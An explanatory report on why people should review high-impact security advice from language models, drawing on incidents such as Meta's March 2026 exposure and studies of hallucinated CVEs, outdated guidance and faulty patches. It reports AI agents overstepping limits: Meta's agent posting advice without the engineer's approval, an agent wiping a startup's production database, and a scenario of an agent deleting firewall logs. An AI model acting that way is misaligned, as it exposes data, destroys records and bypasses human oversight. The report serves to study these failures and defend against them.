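# Human expert review of high-impact security advice from language models

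## What expert review of security advice means

Expert review of security advice means that a qualified person checks a language model's recommendation before anyone acts on it, and has the authority to reject it. Security advice is any recommendation on how to protect, configure, patch or restore a system, an account or a device. Review matters most for high-impact advice, which would cause serious or hard-to-reverse harm if it were wrong and someone followed it. The safeguard is for people and organisations that ask in good faith how to protect their computers and may get a bad answer. Attackers who use models to break into systems are a separate problem.

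### The Meta incident of March 2026

In March 2026, wrong advice from an AI agent helped expose sensitive data inside Meta. An agent is a language model with tools that let it post messages, run commands or change files as well as answer questions. Jyoti Mann first reported the incident in The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, using internal messages and an incident report. A Meta employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent then posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), only the engineer was supposed to see that answer.

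Engadget reports in *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* that the employee who had asked the question followed the advice. For nearly two hours, Meta staff could open company and user data they had no permission to see. Meta rated the event "SEV1", its second-highest internal severity level. Accounts differ slightly on timing. ITPro reports in *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* that the exposure lasted over two hours. *Incident 1471* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such cases, dates the incident to 18 March, but press reports from that week place the events in the previous week.

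Meta confirmed the incident. Its spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled" and that the agent had taken no technical action itself and had only posted inaccurate advice, which a human could also have done. Engadget, citing The Information, adds that a source knew of no evidence that anyone had used the access, and that Meta's internal report attributed the breach to other, unspecified causes as well as the wrong answer. The Verge does not give the question or the faulty step, so readers cannot judge how hard the error would have been to spot.

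Clayton's comparison with a human is partly fair, since colleagues do give each other bad advice. The Verge responded that a human might have tested more and thought harder before sharing. That is a guess about a hypothetical colleague, but it identifies a real difference. A colleague has normally judged their own advice before posting it to the forum, whereas no person had judged the agent's post before it appeared there.

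Nobody approved the post, and apparently nobody tested the advice before applying it, judging by Clayton's remark that Meta would have avoided the incident "had the engineer that acted on that known better, or did other checks". The missing test was probably the more serious gap. Asking the engineer for approval would have kept the answer off the forum only if the engineer had refused, and an engineer who had not examined the advice would have had little reason to refuse. The Verge notes that it is unclear whether the engineer meant to post the answer anyway. Trying the advice on a system without sensitive data might have revealed the problem however the answer reached the forum.

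The disclaimer in the post's footer did not help. Clayton said the employee's reply in the thread showed that they were fully aware they were dealing with a bot. *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, in The Decoder, treats the disclaimer as a point in Meta's favour. It is one, but a disclaimer only identifies the source of an answer, so it doesn't help readers find which line is wrong.

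Limits on the agent's own permissions would not have been enough either, because the person who follows its advice supplies the access it lacks. Nik Kairinos, chief executive of RAIDS AI, an AI safety platform, told ITPro that the agent "just needed a human to trust its output". He has a commercial interest in the subject, but his observation fits the facts.

### Models, hallucinations and retrieval

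A language model is a program that generates text resembling human writing. Developers train it on a very large body of text, typically collected from the internet. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre points out in its February 2024 guidance for managers, *AI and cyber security*, that nobody can filter all of that text, so it probably includes incorrect material. Outdated material is also a problem for security questions, because instructions that were right for one version of a product can be wrong for the next.

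A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or has no source. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a student who guesses when unsure in a hard exam, and argues that training and evaluation reward guessing. Most tests that developers use to measure models penalise admitting uncertainty, so a model that guesses scores better than one that abstains. Plausibility is the important part of the definition for a reviewer, because an administrator will reject a nonsensical command at once but may well run a correctly formed command with one wrong option.

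Developers try to reduce such errors with retrieval, which means fetching current documents and giving them to the model before it answers. How well this works depends on the quality of the documents. In the same month as the Meta incident, after a run of outages on its shopping site, Amazon reported that in one of them an engineer had followed inaccurate advice "that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon does not describe how the tool worked, but drawing an answer from a company's own pages is typical of retrieval.

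AI's role in the other outages is disputed. Fortune (2026) relays a Financial Times report that an internal Amazon document prepared for a meeting had first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon maintains that only one incident involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. It attributes the outage to a user error that its systems allowed to spread too far. It also says that it has updated its internal guidance, and it denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. The detail that matters here, the stale wiki, comes from Amazon's own statement. An engineer could have found the fault only by comparing the advice with a source more current than the wiki page it was based on.

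### CVEs, advisories and primary sources

Much security advice concerns vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software, hardware or a service that an attacker can exploit. A CVE is a public identifier for one known vulnerability, which lets people be sure they are talking about the same flaw. It consists of the letters CVE, a year and a sequence number of at least four digits, as in CVE-2014-12345, a sample from MITRE's *About CVE Records*. The CVE Program's *Terminology* calls plain "CVE" ambiguous because people also use it for the record for an identifier, the whole list and the programme that runs it. OpenSSF's glossary entry *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)* uses it to mean the flaw itself.

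The record for a CVE identifier is short. MITRE lists its contents as the identifier, a brief description and references to reports and advisories. Some identifiers are cited in public before anyone has published the details in a record, and the CVE Program calls these "Reserved but Public". If an assistant describes such a flaw in detail, it must have taken the details from another source or made them up. All identifiers share one format, so a reader has to look up a number to tell whether it is the right one.

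Instructions for dealing with a flaw usually appear in a security advisory, a notice, normally from the vendor, that lists the affected versions and explains what to do. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2018), the international standard for these notices, sets out their elements, including identifiers, affected products, impact, severity, remediation and a revision history. The revision history matters because vendors correct advisories after publication, and a model trained on the first version, or a wiki page copied from it, may still contain the superseded instruction.

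A primary source is the record kept by whoever is responsible for the fact in question, so the right source depends on the question. The CVE record is the authority on which flaw a CVE number refers to, and the vendor's advisory is the authority on which versions need a fix. Neither shows which version a particular company has installed, so someone has to check the machine. An internal wiki is rarely a primary source, except perhaps for what its editors believed when they last updated it.

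### Three meanings of "human in the loop"

The phrase "human in the loop", which organisations often use to explain why a system is safe, covers at least three activities that offer very different protection. Suppose an assistant tells an administrator that a certain CVE affects the company's firewall, names the software release that fixes it, and offers to install that release.

In the weakest arrangement, the software pauses until the administrator clicks a button to approve the action, a step the engineer at Meta never got the chance to take. This stops an agent from acting unobserved and makes one identifiable person responsible for the decision. But the click records only consent, and the administrator may consent without knowing that the advice is false.

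The administrator might instead read the answer and ask whether it sounds right. This catches absurdities and errors that contradict something the reader happens to remember. It is a poor defence against hallucinations, because they are plausible by definition and their tone seldom gives them away. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of overconfidence in language models, found that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedging scored 0.56 as a way to tell right answers from wrong, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A reader should take notice when a model sounds unsure, but should still check answers that sound confident.

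To check the claims against primary sources, the administrator looks up the CVE record to see whether the number applies to this firewall, then reads the vendor's advisory for the affected versions and the release that contains the fix. The administrator also checks which version the firewall is running. Each claim is then tested against a source that the model did not write. Trying a setting on a spare device is the same kind of check, since the product's behaviour is the best evidence of what the setting does.

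Only this last activity is expert review. The reviewer can approve or refuse, as with the button, but bases the decision on evidence. The distinction matters because a company could truthfully say that a person "reviews" everything its AI tools recommend whether its staff click through forty prompts a day or its engineers open the advisory each time.

### Who counts as an expert

An expert reviewer is someone who knows the product, can see the actual state of the system, and has the authority to reject the advice. A job title doesn't guarantee any of these, and someone who lacks one can do only part of the review.

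Clayton's remark that the engineer should have "known better" shows the problem with relying on the person who asks to know the product. People post questions because they do not know the answer, so they are badly placed to check one. The NCSC argues more broadly that the burden of using AI safely should not fall on individual users, who typically lack the expertise to understand or address the risks, and that developers should take responsibility for their customers' security. Its guidance is about AI products in general, but the same reasoning applies to a person deciding whether a model's advice is sound.

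Access to the system matters because questions leave out details. An administrator may ask how to close a hole in "the firewall" without naming the model, the version or the rules already in force. *Wrong with Confidence* examined 471 answers that models gave to questions with missing context. The models stated their assumptions or noted the gap before answering in only 27 cases. The other answers read as though the question had been complete. A consultant with years of experience with the product but no access to the device can confirm that the advice matches the advisory and still miss that the advisory doesn't apply to the version the company runs.

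Authority to refuse a change depends more on how an organisation is run than on the reviewer's skill. A junior technician may spot an error but be unable to stop the change. Knowledge, access and authority can be divided between people. In a small business, the supplier's engineer may know the firewall, while the office manager can log in to it and call off the work. Together they can carry out a review that neither could do alone. A second language model may help them find mistakes, but it cannot replace them, because expert review requires a person who is answerable for the decision.

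How much review is realistic depends on who is asking. A home user trying to recover a locked email account has no colleague to consult, but can read the provider's help pages, which are the primary source, and check the account's settings if they are still accessible. A mistake mostly harms one person, although the loss of an account can be permanent. The nearest expert is the provider's support staff. An assistant that practises deferral, meaning that it withholds a final recommendation or marks it as unapproved and passes the case to an expert, can in practice do little more than refer this user to support.

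When an administrator changes a company firewall on a language model's advice, a mistake can affect people who never saw the model's answer. The firewall controls which traffic may enter or leave the network. A rule that is too broad can expose the machines behind it, and one that is too narrow can cut off the staff and perhaps also the remote connection the administrator would need to undo the change. The company can name a reviewer in advance, and many companies already have change control, under which colleagues assess and approve changes to important systems before anyone makes them. The administrator may well be the person best qualified to review the advice, but it remains unreviewed until someone has compared it with the vendor's advisory and with the rules now running on the device.

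## How security advice from language models goes wrong

An administrator who compares a model's advice with the vendor's advisory may find invented facts, outdated facts, instructions for another version of the product, or a missing step. Sometimes every sentence is correct and the advice is still dangerous for the person who asked. Different faults require different checks. Looking up a CVE number exposes an invented vulnerability in a minute, but does not reveal a missing step. Most research on these faults uses questions from home users, so its results only partly apply to company administrators.

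### Invented facts

CVE numbers are a good way to test whether a model invents facts because anyone can look up the right answer. In *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT 100 real CVE numbers and 100 fake ones, generated with a script and checked against a public vulnerability database. For each number, they asked for a title, the affected product, a severity rating, a date and a description. One evaluator judged that a reader might accept the result as a real advisory for 96% of the real numbers and 97% of the fake ones.

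The evaluator compared the 100 descriptions ChatGPT gave for real numbers with the published ones and judged 95 totally different and none close to the original. When the researchers asked directly about the fake numbers, ChatGPT identified none of them as fake. It did far better when asked to produce the number from the text of a real advisory, getting 94 of 100 right, but it recovered the original number from its own generated advisories only once.

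The experiment took place between April and June 2024, and ChatGPT had no documents to consult. The prompt also required it to return only the labelled fields, which left little room to indicate that it lacked the information. An assistant that looks up the CVE record before answering should do far better, so the rates are out of date. The experiment is still a useful warning that false answers can look convincing. ChatGPT filled in a product, a severity and a date for flaws that do not exist, and the evaluator found the results just as believable as those for real flaws.

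Models also invent product features. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 4 wrongly said Google Workspace can delete inactive user accounts automatically. Google's own guide contradicts this. A company that relied on the answer might leave former employees' accounts open, expecting the software to remove them. Factual errors were the most common reason for very low scores in the study, particularly when a question depended on one precise fact. A single look at the documentation is enough to find such an error, but only if someone thinks the claim needs checking.

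### Outdated facts

Many wrong answers used to be correct. In *Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained*, Prakash, Lee and colleagues (2024) found examples when they tested the advice that GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 give ordinary users. They collected questions mainly from the FAQ pages of government agencies, security companies and product makers. Five researchers then spent six months checking 900 GPT-4 answers against authoritative sources. They rated 73% fully accurate and 68% fully thorough, and only 415 met every standard, including relevance and directness. The team tested Gemini and Llama 3 only on questions that GPT-4 had answered imperfectly, so the study does not rank the three models.

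Password advice was a typical case. All three models recommended mixing letters, numbers and symbols and changing passwords regularly. Research has found that complexity rules make passwords harder to use without making them much safer, and that changing passwords helps little unless someone has reason to suspect a breach. NIST, the American standards institute, no longer supports either practice. The researchers counted 65 answers with outdated or incomplete password guidance.

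The models also treated HTTPS as proof that a website is legitimate. HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a site, which stops others from reading it on the way, but a fraudster can use it on a fake bank page too. By 2019, 58% of phishing addresses used HTTPS. Yet one Llama answer on avoiding phishing included advice to look for the lock icon as a sign that a site was secure and legitimate. The rule may have worked when few fraudsters used encryption, but a user who still follows it will trust most phishing pages.

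Prakash and colleagues suspect that the training text contains too much marketing material and too little recent research, much of which is behind paywalls. They cannot confirm this because developers do not disclose their training data. The age of the text could by itself explain part of the problem. Security guides recommended password complexity rules for years, and those pages are still online beside newer ones that contradict them.

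### Advice for another version or platform

Product instructions go out of date less obviously, because they remain correct for anyone who has not updated. Wrong or incomplete steps through a program's menus were the most common error in the 900-question study, with 169 cases across the three models. For a question about configuring the security features in Safari, Apple's web browser, Gemini's instructions used a "Preferences" menu item that Safari no longer has. A user will notice a missing menu item and look for another answer, but a setting that behaves differently between versions is more dangerous because the instructions appear to work.

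Of the 900 questions, 398 were about a particular product, platform or company. GPT-4 had a 44% chance of giving a fully accurate, thorough and relevant answer to these, compared with 60% for all other questions. It was also less accurate on how-to questions (69%) than on factual ones (76%). Some of the worst results were on authentication and antivirus, which accounted for about four in five of the product-specific questions. This is the most worrying part of the study for administrators, who usually ask about the particular firewall they have to configure.

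Models also make mistakes about which platforms security products support. One Gemini answer included the false claim that AVG Mobile Security for iOS, an antivirus app for iPhones, does not exist. GPT-4 answers included false claims that antivirus products support smartwatches and network storage devices. These mistakes can lead someone to miss a useful tool, or to leave a company's storage device unprotected for years because they believe antivirus software covers it.

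### Omitted steps

Security advice can be accurate but leave out a step it needs to work. A password manager stores all of a person's passwords behind one master password. When Prakash and colleagues asked models what to do after someone had compromised the master password, the models consistently left out revoking access to the affected account and changing every password stored in it. Without those steps, the thief may stay in the account or keep using copied passwords. An owner who has followed the advice has no reason to think anything is wrong.

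Sometimes the models leave out most of what the user needs. When asked how to install an internet-connected camera securely, GPT-4 explained how to mount it but not how to secure it. Other answers lack a necessary warning. All three models recommended making a backup before removing malware from a computer, but didn't warn that the backup may copy the infected files and bring the malware back later.

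A reader who checks only what an answer says can miss an omitted step, because every sentence may match the vendor's documentation. To notice it, the reader has to know the full procedure already or compare the answer with the vendor's list of steps.

### Correct advice that endangers the person who asked

Advice that is sound for most people can harm a particular person. Technology-facilitated abuse, in which someone uses phones, accounts or trackers to monitor or control a partner, is the clearest example. The attacker may live in the same home, know the passwords and notice every change. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) collected questions about such abuse from research literature, Reddit and Quora, and put them to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two chatbots built for abuse survivors, Ruth and Aimee.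 Their prompts stressed the survivor's safety, so the models did not have to infer the danger.

Two researchers rated 268 answers to questions an abuse survivor might ask. They judged 86% imperfect, meaning at least partly inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe. The paper's introduction gives this figure as 81% and adds that 60% of answers lacked critical safety warnings. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 54% for GPT-4o to 74% for Aimee. The specialised chatbots did no better than the general ones, although the National Domestic Violence Hotline in the United States recommends one of them, Ruth.

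Much of the bad advice would be reasonable in other circumstances. On 19 occasions the models recommended securing the Wi-Fi even though the abuser lived with the victim or had probably already installed spyware. They suggested a VPN 21 times for spyware, hijacked accounts or harassment. A VPN hides a user's network address from outside sites, but it does not stop any of these. The most frequent safety faults were missing warnings. In 88 cases the answer did not explain how to avoid alerting the abuser, and in 80 it did not mention that making changes could cause the abuser to escalate. Removing spyware, normally the right step, alerts the abuser in this situation and may destroy evidence that the victim will need.

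Before dividing up the work, the two raters compared their judgements on 30 answers. They agreed substantially on safety (a kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement) and completely on accuracy, but they rated all 30 answers fully accurate, so the comparison could not show whether they would agree about an inaccurate one. The study is also limited by its models, which are now old and do not reason at length before answering. A survey of 114 survivors gives some support to the study's findings on safety. Some participants objected that the answers had ignored the risk of escalation, and some found them "overwhelmingly long" or hard to follow.

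NYU's *When AI gives advice, correct is not enough*, by the research group behind both of these studies, proposes a test: "What happens if the user actually follows this advice?" The test works for companies too. A firewall rule may match the vendor's guide exactly and still lock out the administrator because of how the company has set up its network.

### HelpBench and its long tail

*HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest estimate of how often users will meet errors in security advice from language models. The team took 450 questions from Reddit posts written between 2021 and 2024, fifty for each of nine topics, which include lost accounts, malware, scams and harassment. They reworded every question to protect the people who had posted and to make models less likely to recognise the text. Six researchers, working in pairs, wrote a marking rubric for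 each question. They started with a draft from Google's Gemini and drew on product documentation and their own tests.

Each rubric lists facts a good answer should include and misstatements it should avoid, each worth one to five points. It also gives points for delivery, such as a calm tone and no padding. An answer's score is the share of available points it earns. The researchers collected five answers to each question from each of 18 models, 40,500 in total, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade them.

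The average score was 82%. GPT 5.0 did best, with 87%. Scams were the easiest topic, at 88%, and tools for reporting or removing content were the hardest, at 77%. But there was also a long tail of bad answers. According to the abstract, one in ten answers scored below 65%, but the figure in the results section is 14%, or almost 5,700 answers. The share scoring below 65% ranged from 7% for GPT 5.0 to 36% for Qwen 3.

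On about thirty of the questions (7%), all 18 models averaged below 65%. Checking one model's answer by asking another will help little on those questions.

In one question about secure deletion, the user moves sensitive files into an encrypted folder, or vault, then locks the vault and shreds it. The user is fairly sure that this works and asks whether it is necessary. The method does not fully work, because moving a file into the vault leaves a deleted but possibly recoverable copy outside it. Models correctly described the vault's benefits but missed the leftover copy, and the average score was 53%.

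Meiklejohn and colleagues print one answer to this question and its score. The answer praises the user's method as thorough and doesn't mention the leftover copy. It received 24 of 43 points (55.8%), 11 for content the rubric rewards and 13 for avoiding faults. It got three of those points for putting the most important information first, because it opened with its verdict, even though the verdict was wrong.

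The scores therefore don't measure how much of an answer is true. An answer can be wrong on the main point and still get more than half the points, so some of the answers above 65% may contain serious errors. A correct answer can also lose points for rambling. Qwen 3 did so badly on this part of the rubric that its low scores must partly reflect its style.

With delivery set aside, the models scored between 75% and 89% on the facts that answers should contain. They scored between 7% and 13% on the misstatements that the experts had listed, where lower is better. By this measure, the models left out important information more often than they made a listed misstatement. The comparison is rough because no rubric can list every possible misconception.

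The worst failures again concerned people in danger. When asked about removing spyware, most models gave technical instructions without mentioning that sudden removal could trigger violence. Prakash and colleagues counted the same omission in older models. One model told a user who was hiding from an abuser to wear a disguise to a shop because "abusers rarely go to stores midday". Research on domestic abuse gives no reason to rely on this rule, and a person following it could not safely find out that it was false.

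Newer versions were not reliably better. Within the same family and size of model, score changes ranged from −3% (Grok 4 to Grok 4.20) to +2% (GLM 4.6 to GLM 5.1), except for Qwen, which gained 16% from a low starting point. Larger models had a small advantage or none. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 were one point apart.

HelpBench excludes every question that needs a specific version of an operating system or app to answer, because menus and features change quickly and the rubric would soon be wrong. That makes sense for a test that others will reuse, but it leaves out the questions that matter most to administrators. An administrator's question about a firewall usually depends on its version, and GPT-4 handled product-specific questions worst in the earlier study. The 82% average therefore probably overstates how well the models would advise on company systems.

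Seven of the eight researchers work at Google, and a Google model marked the answers, some of which came from other Google models. This probably made little difference to the main results, because an OpenAI model came first and the automatic marks for factual content had a correlation of 0.96 with the experts' marks, where 1 is perfect. The correlation for delivery was weaker, at 0.78.

### Newer models and web search

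Kim and colleagues tested later models than HelpBench did and got much better results. They drew 270 requests for advice from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots, and sent each one ten times to five models. Three commercial models marked every answer from 1 to 10 against a checklist that GPT 5.5 Pro and Claude 4.7 drafted and two researchers corrected. GPT 5.5 averaged at least 7, or "good", on 98% of the requests, Gemini 3.1 on 94% and Claude 4.7 on 91%. The two models that anyone can download, Qwen 3 and Llama 4, did so on 77% and 47%.

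GPT 5.5's 98% is the share of requests on which the average of its ten answers was good. A user receives only one answer, so the figure does not show that only 2% of its answers are bad. HelpBench counted individual answers, and its questions came from people describing their own problems to a forum, whereas the WildChat set includes multiple-choice questions and requests for definitions. Two Claude 4.7 answers about what HTTPS guarantees contradicted each other, though both scored at least 9.

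Models used as markers can also favour their own answers. GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 each gave their own answers the highest average marks. Kim and colleagues therefore averaged the marks of all three commercial models, which reduces the bias but may not remove it. They also inspected a sample of the highest and lowest marks by hand.

The commercial models had web search switched on, as they would for a typical user. Search may explain some of their lead over Qwen 3 and Llama 4, but the models also differ in size and training, and the commercial ones ran in a mode that lets them reason before answering. Isolating the effect of search would require comparing the same model with and without it. Search should help most with invented and outdated facts, which a current web page can correct. It is less useful to a person whose abuser reads their phone, because safe advice depends on details of their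 home life that aren't on the web.

### Patches that leave the flaw open

Besides recommending fixes, models can write patches, which are changes to a program's code meant to close a flaw. *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), from the password-manager company 1Password, describes a test of ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on six recently disclosed flaws. One was "Copy Fail", which lets an attacker gain higher privileges on Linux. The researchers chose flaws too recent for the models to have learned the solution in training, and each needed changes in several parts of the code. They generated 6,480 patches and analysed 6,080, excluding 400 attempts in which the model appeared to have looked for the official patch.

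Of those 6,080 patches, 26.0% fixed the flaw without causing damage. Another 20.1% fixed it but changed something unrelated, for instance by rejecting valid input along with malicious input. The remaining 53.9% failed to fix the flaw, introduced a new one, or both. The researchers had expected a success rate above 67%.

The reported success rate depends on how success is defined. CyberScoop reported 47%, which is roughly the rate when patches that closed the flaw but altered the program's behaviour are also counted as successes. That may be the right measure for someone worried only about attackers. The 26% figure, which excludes those patches, is more useful to a company that also needs its customers to be able to log in after the update.

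Studies that measure success by rerunning a known attack, or exploit, can report much higher rates still, because a patch can block that attack and leave others open. One of the six flaws 1Password tested was in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, where text from a user could reach a component that would run it as code. Both models often responded by neutralising certain characters in the text. That may stop the demonstrated attack, but the dangerous component stays in place, and a differently written attack may still reach it. A proper repair replaces the component with a restricted one. A test that only reruns the original attack will pass both patches. More than a third of the patches that 1Password counted as closing the flaw were fragile in this sense.

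Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* has a separate category for patches that pass every automated check but do not correctly fix the flaw. The team, which sorted the patches by hand, also cites an earlier study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly patched 33 of 63 flaws, or 52%. It also gives a "semantic correctness rate" of 62% for the same model. If that is the share of correct patches among those that passed the automated checks, then about 53 patches passed and 20 of them were wrong. Counting passes alone would have given a success rate of 84%. The model is old, and Team Atlanta reports steady progress since, but the gap between passing a check and fixing a flaw does not depend on the model's age. The same set of patches can have a high rate of blocking exploits and a low rate of complete repair.

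flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile blog post, makes two points about the 26% figure that deserve an answer. It argues that the automatic grader was wrong about one time in three, in which case the percentages are much less precise than their decimal places suggest. It also objects that the study never measured how well people do on the same task, and points out that the maintainers of Linux and of freenginx, a web server, have shipped faulty fixes themselves. The missing comparison matters more to a company deciding whether a model or an employee should write a patch than to someone who already has a model's patch and needs to know whether it works.

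1Password has since revised its post to acknowledge feedback that its cost limits and use of default settings may have held the models back. It has also published all the patches so that others can test the grading. The company's research page has the same conclusion as the post's headline, that such patches "still require expert human review". The data show that the patches need some form of check, but not that experts would catch the bad ones.

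The researchers picked six flaws with complicated fixes, and results varied widely even among those. Most administrators never write a patch for a product they use, because they install the vendor's. The researchers excluded 400 attempts as cheating because the model had searched for the official patch, and they wanted to know whether it could produce a fix unaided. But an assistant helping a company with a vulnerable server should look for the official patch.

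### When the source material is wrong

The 1Password experiment is also relevant to retrieval, because the researchers varied the information they gave the models. Patches fully succeeded 31% of the time when the models received carefully checked, correct guidance about the flaw and its repair, but 15% of the time when the information was wrong about the cause or the direction of the fix. The overall rate of 26% covers prompts of varying accuracy.

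The experiment supplied the information in the prompt, so it did not test the added difficulty of retrieving the right document. But a retrieved document reaches the model in much the same way, and wrong text halved the success rate in the experiment. The outdated wiki page behind one of Amazon's outages could have caused harm this way. A model may be unable to tell that a page is out of date, particularly if the page has no date and nothing else in the prompt contradicts it.

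Correct documents helped, but more than two-thirds of the patches for these flaws still fell short of full success. Guidance that correctly identifies the cause of a flaw and the direction of the repair does not supply every change the code needs, so a patch can follow it throughout and still be incomplete. The same holds for simpler tasks, such as configuring a firewall from the vendor's manual. An assistant may quote the manual correctly and cite the right page but omit the command that saves the new rules, so they disappear when the device restarts.

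## Which advice is serious enough to need review

Most security advice is not high-impact, and if a company sent every answer to experts, they would soon have too many to review properly. To decide which answers need review, the company can suppose that each one is wrong and ask what would happen if someone followed it. The model's own uncertainty also matters, but it can't replace this test, because even a model that is nearly always right will sometimes be wrong about a system that thousands of people use.

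### Six questions about consequences

Six questions cover most of the ways in which a mistake becomes expensive:

- How many systems or people would the change affect?
- Can someone undo it, and how quickly?
- Does it weaken a protection or give anyone more access?
- Would anyone notice a mistake?
- Does it destroy evidence?
- Does anyone's physical safety depend on it?

Reach is usually the easiest factor to judge. A bad setting that would inconvenience one laptop's owner can stop everyone from working if it is in a policy that covers every company laptop.

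Undoing a change is often harder than it looks. A firewall rule that cuts off the administrator's remote connection takes one command to reverse, but someone may have to drive to the building to type it. If anyone had copied data during the two hours of exposure at Meta, restoring the permissions would not have brought it back. Deletion is the extreme case. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* mentions that an AI agent wiped the production database of PocketOS, a startup, in nine seconds. A person who pastes in a wrong delete command can lose data just as fast.

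Advice that weakens a protection often appears to work. In an example from the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man's guidance on overreliance on language models, a user asks how to fix a system problem, and the model suggests disabling security settings, copying secrets into a tool or running commands the user does not understand. This may well fix the problem, leaving the user no reason to look again. People complain within minutes when a mistake locks them out, but nobody complains when it lets too many people in. Changes that widen access therefore deserve more suspicion than changes that narrow it.

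People investigating a break-in rely on logs, the records a system keeps of what happened on it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which five American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies co-wrote, describes an AI agent that installs security patches. A malicious insider asks it to patch every device and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. Even when nobody intends harm, a model could cause the same loss by suggesting that an administrator delete old logs to free disk space. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has approved it.

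Physical safety can depend on a phone as well as on industrial equipment. NYU recommends asking who controls the device, account or network, and whether a change could trigger retaliation or close off safer options. These questions matter most in cases of domestic abuse, where a change can alert the abuser.

A single "yes" is enough to require review where a mistake could injure someone, destroy evidence or cause a serious, irreversible loss. Advice that weakens a protection or widens access needs review if it affects anyone besides the person asking, or if it opens a system to the internet. A change that affects many people can skip review only if a mistake would be obvious at once and reversible within minutes. These thresholds are judgements, and a hospital would reasonably set them lower than a design studio.

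### Six requests, sorted

An explanation of what a firewall is needs no review. It doesn't change any system, and a reader who gets a slightly wrong idea can correct it later.

**Choosing a password manager** for personal use needs no review. The user can switch products if the first disappoints them, and the vendor's documentation will confirm whether it runs on their devices. They should also ask whether they need the product at all, since NYU lists over-prescription of security products among the recurring faults in models' advice. A company choosing for all its staff should have the advice reviewed, because a poor choice would put everyone's passwords at risk, the weakness might go unnoticed for years, and moving hundreds of people to another product is slow.

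**Opening a port on an internet-facing server** needs review. A port is a numbered entry point through which other machines reach a service, so opening one can expose that service to anyone on the internet. Exposing a service by mistake is hard to notice because it still works for its intended users. Closing the port takes seconds but does not remove an intruder who has already come through it. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that automated attack tools mostly exploit simple weaknesses, such as default passwords and misconfigurations. The NCSC, the UK's cyber security agency, advises restricting as many externally reachable services as possible to staff and partners. The reviewer should therefore check whether the port needs to be open to everyone, as well as whether the command is correct.

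**Changing an identity provider's access policy** needs review even when the edit is one line long. An identity provider checks who people are when they log in and controls which applications they may open. A rule that is too strict can lock out the whole company, including the administrators needed to fix it. A rule that is too loose may give former employees or outsiders access to every application, and no user will report the problem. Trying the policy on a small group first reduces the damage from a lockout, but it is less likely to reveal excess access, because a test group of authorised staff includes nobody the policy should refuse.

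**Wiping a compromised machine** needs review before the wipe starts. Wiping is often the right way to remove an intruder, but it also destroys evidence of how they got in and which other machines they reached. Without that evidence, the company may reinstall the machine with the same weakness. The usual IT contact may not be the right reviewer. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man's *Annual Threat Update 2025-2026* warns that in-house staff or a managed IT provider may not be suited to removing an attacker and recovering from an account compromise or ransomware. Disconnecting the machine from the network is usually a good step while waiting for review, because it limits further damage and is reversible.

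**Advice to patch an industrial controller** needs review by someone who knows the plant. A controller is a computer that runs physical equipment such as a pump or a production line. Installing a patch may restart the controller or change how it behaves, and the equipment may be unsafe to stop without preparation. A test that looked only for weakened security would miss this risk, because a patch strengthens protection. Rik Ferguson of Forescout, a security vendor, says in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that in such environments "the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as the attack itself". He was speaking about automated defence, but a patch installed by hand can cause the same disruption. The reviewer should also decide how to protect the controller until it is patched, because waiting leaves a known flaw open.

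### How official schemes draw the line

The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man sorts uses of language models mainly by type of task. The safer uses are drafting generic text and summarising public material that isn't sensitive, with checks. The higher-risk uses include security configuration, code deployment, legal and personnel decisions, and anything involving sensitive data. The Centre asks organisations to require human review of high-impact outputs, such as customer advice, policy decisions, system changes and external communications.

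A list of tasks is easy for staff to remember and apply, but it treats all configuration changes alike. Changing a setting on a spare test machine counts as higher risk, although the worst outcome is that someone has to reinstall it. The centre also wants a qualified person or trusted source to check any answer that affects safety, money, legal position or security, which, read literally, covers nearly all security advice. The six questions take longer to use, but they let staff distinguish a change to a test machine from a change to the identity provider.

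The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners come closer to sorting by consequence. They tell organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require human approval where errors would have serious consequences, such as when resetting systems or deleting critical records. They also say that the people who design or operate the system, not the AI, must decide when it needs approval. Likelihood is the hardest of the three criteria to apply to a single piece of advice, because the reader rarely knows how often the model is wrong on that exact subject. Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, similarly proposes human approval for "high-stakes or irreversible actions".

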